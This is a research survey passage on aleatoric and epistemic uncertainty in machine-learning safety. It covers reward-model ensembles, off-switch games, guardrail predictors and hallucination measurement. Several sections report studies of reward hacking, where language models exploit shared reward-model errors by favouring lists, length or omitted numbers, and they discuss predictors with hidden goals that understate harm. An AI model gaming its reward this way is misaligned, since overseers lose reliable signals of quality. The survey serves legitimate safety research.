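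None of these checks shows whether the size of the score is correct. Developers need two independent labels for some of the inputs to check that. Suppose an ensemble's members give probabilities of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 for every input in a large group. If the true probabilities are split evenly among those values, two labels for the same input should agree 77% of the time. If they agree only 50% of the time, the true probability is 0.5 for every input, and the members' disagreement came from training. The check also detects hedging. If people press the right button twice on each of Young's boxes, the digits will match 82% of the time, even though every member gives 50% and the formula gives zero epistemic uncertainty.

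## How safety-oriented machine learning uses the distinction

Engineers have to guard against failures whose frequency they can estimate and failures nobody has thought of. The philosopher Niklas Möller's definition of safety, which Varshney and Alemzadeh apply to machine learning, covers both kinds. Under this definition, making a system safer means reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of outcomes bad enough to count as harm.

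### Risk, uncertainty and harm

An unwanted outcome counts as harm only if its cost to people exceeds some threshold, so a spam filter that hides an email isn't a safety problem. Risk is the expected cost when the probabilities of the outcomes are known, and epistemic uncertainty is present when nobody fully knows them. Below the threshold, developers need only reduce risk, as in Varshney's example of choosing how much to compress a video stream. Society doesn't decide very consistently how much harm is acceptable. Varshney and Alemzadeh contrast hundreds of thousands of deaths a year in motor vehicles with tens in commercial aircraft.

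Suppose a hospital is choosing between two infusion pumps for 1,000 patients. Long records show that the first pump harms 1 patient in 1,000. The second is new. Its engineers think there is a 90% chance that it never fails, and a 10% chance that a design fault makes it harm 1 patient in 100. The expected number of injured patients is one for either pump, so expected harm per patient doesn't distinguish them. But the chance of five or more injuries is about 0.4% with the first pump and 9.7% with the second, because a design fault would affect every patient.

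Some decision theorists hold that probability can represent all uncertainty, and they could fairly object that the comparison of the pumps used only probability. If five injuries together are more than five times as bad as one, the hospital can include that in the cost. If a test might reveal the fault, the value of information puts an upper limit on the test's worth. Neither step requires a separate term for epistemic uncertainty. Varshney and Alemzadeh mention this objection in one sentence and keep the distinction, following Möller.

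The best reply is that the 10% is somebody's judgement, whereas records support the figure for the first pump. Another engineer might say 1% or 30%, which would change the expected number of injuries from 1 to 0.1 or 3. The objector can average over these opinions too, but the result depends on the weight given to each. Both sides would test the new pump before buying it if they could. If testing were impossible, the objector would act on the best available average, while a follower of Möller would pay extra for the pump with the long record.

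Möller's definition doesn't specify how to weigh risk against epistemic uncertainty, so the hospital can't use it to determine how much extra to pay. Reducing epistemic uncertainty also doesn't always improve safety by itself. A test that confirms the design fault removes the uncertainty and raises the expected number of injuries from one to ten. The patients are safer only if the hospital then refuses the pump.

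### Four strategies from engineering

Möller and Sven Ove Hansson sorted the safety measures of many industries into four strategies: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Varshney and Alemzadeh look for a machine-learning version of each.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, such as by filling an airship with a nonflammable gas instead of hydrogen. In machine learning, this means using models that people can read and leaving out features that don't cause the outcome. The IBM team that predicted resignations converted decision trees into written rules, which allowed the team to notice the misleading pattern in the contracts of employees from acquired companies. The team also needed features that cause resignation because IBM wanted to know whom to offer a raise, and a feature that is only correlated with resignation is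 a poor guide to a raise's effect. Explaining an unreadable model afterwards doesn't count as inherently safe design, because the explanation isn't the rule the model uses.

Leaving out a feature gives the model less information about each case, so it can increase aleatoric uncertainty. The team accepts less accurate predictions on familiar data to be more confident that the predictions will hold up elsewhere. The strategy also depends on whether the person reading the model can recognize patterns that won't hold up. Anyone at IBM could see that a rule about expiring contracts would stop working, but a quirk in a medical scanner's output might look like a real symptom.

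Safety reserves are the extra strength that engineers build in. A bridge that must carry 10 tonnes but can hold 30 has a safety factor of 3 and a safety margin of 20 tonnes. For a learner, let θ stand for whatever is unknown about the cases it will meet. Let R(h, θ) be the risk of hypothesis *h* for a given θ, and R\*(θ) the lowest risk achievable by someone who knew θ. The equivalent of a margin is to choose the *h* that minimises

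max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R\*(θ)]

and the equivalent of a factor uses the ratio R(h, θ)/R\*(θ) instead.

For example, suppose a model must forecast the probability of complications after an operation. The rate was 10% at the hospital that supplied the data, but the rate at the new hospital, θ, could be anything from 10% to 40%, and nothing else distinguishes the patients. With squared error, the expected loss of a forecast *h* at the new hospital is θ(1 − θ) + (h − θ)². The first term is R\*(θ), the aleatoric part, and the second is the gap.

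| What the developer minimises | Forecast | Loss if the rate is 10% | Loss if the rate is 40% | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the old data | 10% | 0.090 | 0.330 | 0.090 |
| Worst-case loss | 40% | 0.180 | 0.240 | 0.090 |
| Worst-case gap | 25% | 0.113 | 0.263 | 0.023 |
| Worst-case ratio | 21% | 0.103 | 0.275 | 0.035 |

Minimising the worst-case loss leads to a forecast of 40%, because complications are least predictable at that rate and the loss there is high whatever the forecast. Subtracting R\*(θ) removes the part of the loss that no forecast can change and leaves only the part due to not knowing the rate. This protection holds only if the true rate is within the range the developer chose. If the true rate is 60%, the gap for the 25% forecast is 0.1225, more than five times the planned maximum.

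The unknown θ can also represent the kind of patient the model will be used on. Varshney argues that when a model will be used on only a few patients, its largest error matters more than its average error. Developers can also limit unfairness by requiring that a protected group's risk of harm be at most 5/4 of everyone else's, so if the others face a risk of 8%, the limit is 10%. This rule would be just as necessary if the developer knew both risks exactly, so it has little to do with epistemic uncertainty.

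The third strategy, safe fail, covers fuses, safety valves and the dead man's switch that stops a train if its driver lets go. The machine learning counterpart is the reject option, in which the model declines to answer and a person usually takes over the case. Developers often have the model reject inputs near the decision boundary, where it switches from one answer to the other and its probabilities are close to 50%. Varshney and Alemzadeh object that this works only where training data are plentiful.

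A model trained on patients aged 40 to 70 might give a 50% chance of complications at age 55, with the log-odds rising by 1 every five years. It would then give 73% at 60 and 99.97% at 95, even though its training data included no one over 70. The extra confidence at 95 comes entirely from extrapolating the linear trend in the log-odds. A trigger based on closeness to the decision boundary would refer the 55-year-old to a doctor, even though the uncertainty may be aleatoric and the doctor unable to reduce it. It would let the model decide about the 95-year-old. For rare combinations of features, Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend always sending the case to a person, as the IBM team did with its unusual employee in Australia. This requires an estimate of how much similar data the model was trained on.

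Procedural safeguards are measures outside the system's core design, such as training, warnings and audits. Software can guide inexperienced users who might otherwise choose the wrong training data. Publishing the code lets outsiders look for hazards, but they also need the data, which determine much of the model's behaviour. The training data for surgical robots often show well-trained surgeons practising simple stitches, which leaves out most of what goes wrong in an operation. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest simulating failed controls, noisy sensors and mistaken commands from novices. They also searched 14 years of American reports on medical-device incidents to find out which failures cause serious harm. Both methods add information from a different source, so they can reduce uncertainty that more footage of the same stitches would not.

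### A fatal crash

Varshney and Alemzadeh discuss a 2016 crash in which a car on autopilot failed to brake for a truck, killing the car's driver (they mistakenly write that the truck driver died). They attribute the crash to an extremely rare combination of circumstances: the truck stood high off the road, was white against a bright sky, and was positioned across the road.

It was the first known death in over 130 million miles with that system. One death is very little evidence about the death rate. If deaths occur at random at a constant rate, a first death after 130 million miles is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with any rate from one death per 35 million miles to one per 5 billion.

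The right remedy depends on why the software missed the truck. If the camera image contained too little contrast for anyone to find the truck, the uncertainty was aleatoric given that image, and more pictures from the same camera would not have helped, though a different sensor might have. If a careful observer could have found the truck in the image, but the software had learned from too few trucks seen from the side, the uncertainty was epistemic and more examples might have removed it. Varshney and Alemzadeh treat the crash as an example of epistemic uncertainty without separating these possibilities.

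Handing control to the driver is difficult in such a case because a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres in the two seconds a driver might need to react. When decisions take milliseconds, Varshney and Alemzadeh see no alternative to mechanisms that automatically stop the system in a reasonable way. Low confidence can't trigger such a mechanism when the software confidently classifies the side of a truck as sky, so researchers want a separate detector for unfamiliar scenes.

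### Penalising disagreement among reward models

AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, faces a similar problem when a system learns its goal from examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model. Eventually, the answers often get worse even as their scores keep rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

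Much of the trouble is epistemic. The reward model learned from a fixed set of comparisons, and training pushes the language model towards answers unlike any in that set, where the reward model's errors are larger. A natural response is to train several reward models and distrust high scores on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Here is how they would rate three invented answers, with λ = 0.5:

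| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, decent | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B, fools one model | 6, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 0.88 |
| C, fools all five | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mean prefers B to A, while the two cautious rules prefer A. All three rules put C first.

Coste and colleagues used a much larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained five smaller ones on its choices. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. In one test, the language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and the ensemble picked the one it scored highest. Ensembles improved the final quality over single reward models by about 30% when the labels were clean and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation in this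 test, but averaging the models' scores did when the labels were noisy.

When the language model was trained directly on the scores, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality. With noisy labels, disagreement among the reward models increased about 2.5-fold when the language model was trained on their mean score, compared with 20% under the variance rule. Training on the mean had evidently steered the language model towards answers that some reward models overrated.

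*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports a similar result for summaries, with significant over-optimisation when using the mean and none when using a penalty for uncertainty. It also notes that the penalty may discourage good unfamiliar answers along with bad ones.

The three rules are closely related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from one formula, in which β sets the degree of caution:

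effective reward = −β ln (average of e^(−score/β))

The formula gives the mean when β is very large and the lowest score when β is close to zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, it reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For answer B with β = 1, the exact formula gives 1.69, but the variance rule gives 0.88, which is lower than any of the five scores. The variance is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble, and the typical error with five members is about 71%.

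Hahami and colleagues also derive a mirror-image formula from a Bayesian starting point, which raises the reward of uncertain answers instead of lowering it. The cautious version assumes an adversary who can shift the probabilities towards low rewards, within limits. This resembles the dispute over Möller's definition. Someone who trusts her posterior completely has no reason to penalise uncertainty, since the mean already gives the expected reward. The penalty protects against a faulty posterior, but its size is calculated from that same posterior, so the result is only as informative as that distribution, as Hahami and colleagues acknowledge.

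Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, treats disagreement within an ensemble as epistemic uncertainty and disagreement among human annotators as aleatoric uncertainty, and combines the two to decide how far to trust a reward. She reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking than nine other methods, on decision problems and simulated control tasks that are far simpler than conversation. The two signals justify caution for different reasons. When annotators disagree about an answer, the estimate of their average opinion may still be accurate, so discounting the answer mainly favours uncontroversial ones, which may be a sensible goal but doesn't protect against error.

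### When every reward model makes the same mistake

Answer C in the table is the serious problem for ensembles. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for such answers using human preference data. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models, also with different seeds, for a total of 25 per task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data but disagreed on answers that a language model produced after training against one of them.

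Reward models that shared their pretraining tended to overrate the same answers, so the researchers compared ensembles with shared and separate pretraining. A larger model preferred the summary chosen by a single reward model to the starting model's summary in 85.3% of cases. That rose to 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining, which takes more compute to build.

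Even the diverse ensembles gave higher scores to answers with some undesirable features. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data, but about half of the language model's answers after training against the ensemble. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and removed numbers, which avoids the risk of getting them wrong. Every reward model in the ensemble scored these changes favourably, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles detect uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that far from the training data all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

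Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the limit mathematically. Suppose each of five judges makes an error with two independent parts, one that all the judges share and one of its own. Averaging divides the variance of the individual parts by five and leaves the shared part unchanged, whereas disagreement depends only on the individual parts. In this example, each judge has an error variance of 1.1 in both panels:

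| Panel of five | Shared variance | Individual variance | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | 0 | 1.1 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Similar judges | 1 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.08 |

The panel of similar judges has one eleventh as much disagreement as the other panel, but the error variance of its average is almost five times as large. Choosing the panel with less disagreement would therefore mean choosing the worse one.

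Detecting an error that all the judges share requires evidence of quality other than their scores, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. If every judge overrated lists by one point, the scores would be the same as if lists deserved the extra point, so nothing calculated from the scores could distinguish the two cases.

If the outside measure is noisy, its noise looks the same as an error the judges share. Two measures with independent errors solve this, for the same reason that two independent labels per input reveal a forecaster's epistemic error. But independent measures are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab found that the rankings of two outside judges from different model families had a correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. They also tried to calculate a guarantee for maths answers from 80 pairs, and estimate that a useful guarantee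 would take around 100,000 pairs.

Their experiments support averaging but not the more elaborate rules. On 120 test problems, with 32 attempts at each by a weak language model, a five-judge average chose a correct answer 10% of the time, although about 37% of the problems had a correct attempt available. Panels of five did better than single judges by 2.8 percentage points. None of the cautious or weighted rules clearly improved on the average. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the mean usually performed at or near the top, which is hard to reconcile with Coste and colleagues' finding that caution helped. The amount of search may explain part of the difference, since choosing among 12,500 answers gives far more chances to pick one that a single reward model overrates than choosing among 32 or 64.

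Other evidence suggests that disagreement among ensemble members is a weak measure of a reward model's epistemic uncertainty. In 2022 work that Afrin and Shihab cite, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving used this disagreement to choose new comparisons for people to label, and it worked no better than choosing at random. Their estimates of epistemic uncertainty were only weakly related to the model's actual errors. They suspected this was because all the ensemble members came from the same pretrained model.

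### Agents that ask before acting

An agent that takes actions can respond to uncertainty by asking a person first. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this in 2016 as the "off-switch game", in which a robot can act, do nothing, or let a person decide. Suppose the robot assigns a 60% probability to an action being worth 10 to its user and a 40% probability to it being worth −10. Acting has an expected value of 2. If the user knows the action's true value and will veto it if it is harmful, asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The difference of 4 is the value of information, so the robot should ask unless the drawbacks of asking outweigh that gain.

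The robot needs a distribution over what the user might want, and its reason to ask comes entirely from the spread of that distribution. If all its hypotheses assign the action a value of 10, it calculates that asking gains nothing, and any small penalty for asking makes it act without asking. It will do so even if the true value is −10, so the robot is most dangerous when its hypotheses are wrong in the same way.

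A more cautious design judges each action by the worst case among the models of the world that remain plausible. In the example, this robot would value the action at −10 and refuse to take it without approval. In 2020, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed an idealised agent of this kind that can defer to a human mentor. They proved that, if the agent is pessimistic enough, it is unlikely to cause an event of a kind that has never happened before. The proof assumes that the agent's class of models includes the true one. If it doesn't, the truth may be much worse than the worst case among the agent's models.

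### A predictor that keeps many theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose building this kind of caution into a "Scientist AI" that doesn't pursue goals. It has two parts. One generates theories to explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. The system is meant to weigh the theories by their posterior probability instead of relying on one. Developers could use it as a guardrail that estimates the chance that another system's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high.

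Suppose two theories explain the data. One has a posterior weight of 70% and gives an action a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, while the other has a weight of 30% and gives it a 20% chance. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would report 0.1%. The weighted average is 6.07%, so a guardrail that used it with a limit of 1% would block the action.

This guardrail compares one averaged probability with a limit, much as Chow's rule does, so it doesn't need separate figures for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. It needs only an average that properly accounts for ignorance. Suppose one of the two possible digits on Young's right button would set off an explosion. After any number of left presses, the correct posterior still gives a 50% chance of an explosion, so the guardrail blocks pressing the right button. An ensemble whose members have all learned to predict 50% would be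 equally safe here, even though the usual formula would report no epistemic uncertainty. The distinction becomes useful after the guardrail has blocked the action, when someone has to decide whether an investigation could show that the action is safe.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea into a formal argument. Before training, the system would convert ordinary text into records of who claimed what. An article stating that a drug is safe would become evidence that its author made that claim, and the predictor would have to infer whether the claim is true. This could give some protection against errors that many sources share. If a hundred articles repeat one false statement, a model that imitates text will probably repeat it too, whereas a predictor that models why the articles agree can account for the possibility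 that they all copied the same source. The paper sets out requirements for this conversion but does not give a finished algorithm.

The predictor then learns to approximate the posterior, and its training never rewards it for what happens after someone uses its answers. For harder questions, another network generates relevant hypotheses, and the predictor averages over a small sample of them. If a hypothesis with a weight of 2% is the only one that predicts a disaster, 20 random draws from the posterior would miss it about two times out of three. The generating network therefore has to find the hypotheses that matter for safety more reliably than random sampling would.

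The deployed system can also decline to answer, which it does if answering would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with staying silent. Comparing the two makes sense because silence can also be harmful, for instance when a doctor needs to know about a drug interaction.

The main theorem gives conditions under which training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm despite the guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such patterns are rare among the predictors that training might produce, and that training does not favour them because it ignores the consequences of predictions. But the theorem covers only predictors with hidden goals, not harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Its measure of danger also relies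 on the ideal posterior, which may be wrong.

A gap in the data can therefore cause the pattern that is improbable according to the theorem. If none of its theories includes a certain hazard, the predictor will underestimate that hazard in every question that involves it, even without a hidden goal or any disagreement among the theories. More computing power would bring the predictor closer to its posterior, but the posterior would still omit the hazard. Someone would have to supply evidence of the hazard from another source or add a theory that allows for it.

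## The distinction in language models

The predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose would estimate the probability that a statement is true, whereas existing language models estimate the probability of the next word, which depends on much more than the model's factual knowledge.

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. An answer can have a low probability because there are many ways to word it, because the question has several good answers, or because the model hasn't learned the answer.

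Suppose a model answers the kichwa question ten times, giving "head" four times, "the head" three times and "tail" three times. The entropy is about 1.57 bits if each wording counts as a separate answer, and about 0.88 bits if "head" and "the head" count as the same answer. The difference of 0.69 bits is uncertainty about whether to write "the".

Neither figure shows why the answers have two different meanings. A model that knows all about horses could give the same ten answers to "Name one end of a horse", since a horse has a head and a tail. Or a user might describe two coin tosses, one heads and one tails, and then ask how "the coin" landed. The answers could again split seven to three, although the model knows both results and is unsure only which coin the user means.

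### Counting meanings instead of wordings

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed a way to remove the effect of wording:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second language model judges whether two answers imply each other in the context of the question, and if they do, they go in the same group.
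3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculate the entropy across groups. If the model's probabilities aren't available, count the answers instead, as in the kichwa example.

The method is meant to detect "confabulations", wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. When asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. If the model said that "kichwa" means "tail" all ten times, semantic entropy would be zero and the method would miss the error. Farquhar and colleagues do not claim that it detects such consistent errors.

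The tests of semantic entropy covered six models and five sets of questions, with 400 questions from each set. The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, while entropy over wordings averaged 0.691. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave 0.698. The method sometimes grouped answers incorrectly. For example, when a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method put these in different groups and classified the answer as a confabulation.

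Farquhar and colleagues state that they don't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, but they also attribute the errors they detect to a lack of knowledge. That inference is reasonable for trivia questions with one right answer but weaker for their questions from Google searches. According to *Position*, the paper on language-model agents, an earlier study found ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in the collection that the Google questions came from.

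Several later papers improve the measurement of uncertainty without separating the two kinds. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) estimates semantic entropy from a model's internal activations, which avoids generating ten answers but is less accurate than the best methods that generate several. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) makes better use of a small number of answers. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that a single entropy figure is unreliable because small changes to a model can greatly alter the probabilities of its answers.

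### Finding out what a model could have known

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses a large language model to identify when a smaller one is unsure because it lacks knowledge. Many words could follow "Vänern is", so even a perfect model would be unsure of the next one. Hardly any could follow "Vänern is the largest lake in", so a model that is unsure there probably lacks knowledge. The researchers ran both models on the same text and looked at tokens about which the small model was unsure. They labelled its uncertainty epistemic if the large model was nearly certain, and "aleatoric-like" if the large model was also unsure.

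They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict these labels from the small model's internal activations alone. The small model had 7 billion parameters and the large one 30 billion, and the text came from Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended. To prevent the probe from just measuring the small model's entropy, they compared tokens with similar entropy, for example between 2 and 3 bits (as unpredictable as a choice among four to eight equally likely tokens). The probe's AUROC was 0.94, against 0.54 for the small model's entropy. The same probe scored 0.82 on computer code and 0.79 on parliamentary proceedings, so it hadn't merely learned patterns specific to Wikipedia.

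These results come from an easier version of the task that left out tokens about which the large model was moderately certain. Including them reduced accuracy from about 85% to 75% for one pair of models, where guessing would give 50%. The labels also depend on what the large model has learned. If neither model has learned someone's birthday, both will spread their probabilities over many dates, and the scheme will label the uncertainty aleatoric. The probe therefore detects whether a bigger model could answer the question. That is useful to a developer who can pass the question to a bigger model, but less useful to one already using the biggest available.

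Repeated prompting needs only one model. Researchers show the model a possible answer and ask again to see whether the hint changes its prediction. Johnson and colleagues trained networks on paired labels for this test, but researchers who use repeated prompting hope that ordinary training has already taught the model to respond correctly. Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed "iterative prompting" in 2024 as a way to estimate epistemic uncertainty, and Ahdritz and colleagues tested their own version.

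Ahdritz and colleagues began with an artificial language of questions, each with an answer of 0 or 1. For half the types of question, the answer was chosen at random once and then fixed, like the meaning of the word "kichwa". For the others, a new answer was drawn each time, like the toss of a fair coin. A small transformer initially gave both answers about the same probability. When given the question with an answer attached, it predicted that answer for questions with fixed answers, even if the attached answer was wrong, and kept its original prediction for the others.

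The test worked much less well on real text. With LLaMA models of 7 billion parameters, the AUROC was about 0.7, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the model's own entropy. It fell to 0.61 for a 30-billion-parameter model, and for the Pythia family of models the test did no better than guessing. The results also depended on a marker indicating that the hint came from a separate document. Without the marker, the AUROC was 0.56. A model that copies whatever it has just read will appear to lack knowledge about everything, so the test measures a model's tendency to copy as well as its lack of knowledge.

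### How ambiguous questions distort the scores

More recent tests have focused on ambiguity. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) identifies two opposite errors in uncertainty scores. When a question had many acceptable answers, right answers received higher scores, which made them harder to distinguish from wrong ones. Ambiguous questions received lower scores than questions the models got wrong, because the models often settled on one interpretation and answered with apparent confidence. The models almost never asked what the user meant.

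Semantic entropy can therefore be high for the horse question, where either answer will do, and zero for the two tossed coins if the model always picks the same coin. For some models, asking them to state their confidence in words was a better way to detect ambiguity. Failing to detect ambiguity matters in medicine, where a patient's question may leave out a symptom or a dose. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) reports that methods for measuring total uncertainty get significantly worse when a medical query is ambiguous.

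A more direct approach is to write several clarified versions of the question and see whether the answers change. Suppose someone asks "Who won the championship in 2024?" and could equally well mean football or basketball. Team X won the football and Team Y the basketball. All amounts here are in bits:

| | Total uncertainty | Removed by clarifying | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows both winners | 1 | 1 | 0 |
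| The model guesses between X and Y for either sport | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The middle figure is mutual information. Here it measures ambiguity, because the unknown quantity is what the user meant, and these papers class ambiguity as aleatoric. The remaining uncertainty is epistemic, because it comes from the model's ignorance. The same formula divided the uncertainty about the coins, but there the mutual information was the epistemic part.

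*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that answers can be misleading evidence of ambiguity, and the championship example shows one way this can happen. The question is equally ambiguous in both rows, but a model that has learned neither winner gives the same guesses for either sport, so the method finds no ambiguity. The paper proposes estimating ambiguity from the plausible interpretations themselves. This also avoids answering every version of a question when the system may end up requesting clarification anyway. A drawback is that a list of interpretations doesn't show whether the ambiguity affects the answer. If one club had won both championships, for example, a model that had learned this could answer without clarification.

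Separating ambiguity seems useful. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), adding information about ambiguity to an uncertainty score improved predictions of a model's errors for every model, dataset and score in the study. The AUROC reached 0.904 on TriviaQA. However, some of the predictors had to be trained on questions labelled as ambiguous or clear, which many fields lack.

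### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual tests would discourage a model from admitting ignorance even if its developer could measure that ignorance accurately. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer them from other facts. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once. By a statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further birthdays from the same source would belong to people the text hasn't mentioned. A model that states birthdays as often as its source does must guess about these people, and it will nearly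 always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's error rate will be at least about the share of facts that appear once. With 100 million training examples, the corrections in their formula lower the minimum in this example by about 2 percentage points, to about 18%.

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, and the errors in real text would make the problem worse. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the original 2024 version of the theory defined a fact as any statement that could occur in the source documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it made a true statement that isn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by dividing possible outputs directly into valid ones and errors.

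According to the argument about grading, errors persist after post-training, the stage in which developers try to make the model helpful and accurate, because most tests reward guessing. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, so even a birthday picked at random scores better on average than "I don't know".

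Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question's instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. (They give the penalty for a 75% target as 2 points, but their formula gives 3.) Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions and each knows 500 of the answers. On the rest, one model says "I don't know" and the other guesses, with a 20% chance of being right:

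| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 600 |
| 1 (target 50%) | 500 | 200 |
| 3 (target 75%) | 500 | −600 |
| 9 (target 90%) | 500 | −3,000 |

The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide could still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing false statements. They recommend changing the existing tests because a few extra hallucination tests would do little to offset the many that reward guessing.

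Kalai and colleagues' rule is equivalent to Chow's rule with a penalty of 1 − *t* for refusing, so it depends only on total uncertainty. It doesn't help the model choose between saying "I don't know", "nobody can know" and "which coin do you mean?" They acknowledge that their definition of an error doesn't cover questions whose meaning depends on something the user hasn't said.

The arithmetic is convincing, but there is less evidence that grading is the main reason models still hallucinate. The benchmark survey shows what tests reward but doesn't measure how much those rewards changed any particular model. Kalai and colleagues also reprint a chart showing that GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. That fits their account, but reinforcement learning was not used only to raise test scores.

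Language models also make some errors when no facts are missing. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, although the prompt contained the word. R1, a related model that works through problems step by step, counts letters reliably. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's mistake to a poor model for the task, which corresponds to Hüllermeier and Waegeman's "model uncertainty".

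Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *Position* cites the 2024 theory, among other work, as evidence that language models will never entirely stop hallucinating. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the 2025 paper, argues that they could, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The theorem partly supports both claims. It covers models that remain calibrated to their training text. It does not cover a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and declines all others, which would never hallucinate but would be of little use for most questions.

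Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) develop the proposal further in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They call for "open-rubric" versions of existing tests, in which the model is told the penalty for a wrong answer. A good model should abstain more often as the penalty rises. The notebook *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy* lets other researchers test four leading models on 4,326 factual questions under different instructions about abstaining.

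### How well current models abstain

Models vary widely in how often they flag questions they can't answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 nonexistent microbe species, with instructions that allowed the answer "NA" for an unknown species. Overall, the models answered "NA" 66% of the time and invented an assessment 34% of the time. GPT-5-nano classified 99.5% of the names as unknown and GPT-5 classified 97.5%, but the small model Llama-3.2-3b-instruct classified only 8%.

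Developers of all these models face much the same benchmarks, so grading alone can't explain the differences. The test is also fairly easy to pass, because a model that answered "NA" to everything would get a perfect score. Invented names are an extreme case, since the model has learned nothing about them, whereas people more often ask about real things that the model has learned a little about.

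The blog Live in the Future gives second-hand "hallucination rates" on the knowledge test AA-Omniscience for three models from the first half of 2026: 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These are presumably percentages of the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. They can't be percentages of all the questions, since the same table lists GPT-5.5 as answering 57% correctly. If so, GPT-5.5 usually guessed when it didn't know the answer, while Opus 4.7 more often abstained. A high score on invented microbes therefore doesn't guarantee that a developer's later models will abstain on difficult questions about real things.

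### Agents that can ask questions

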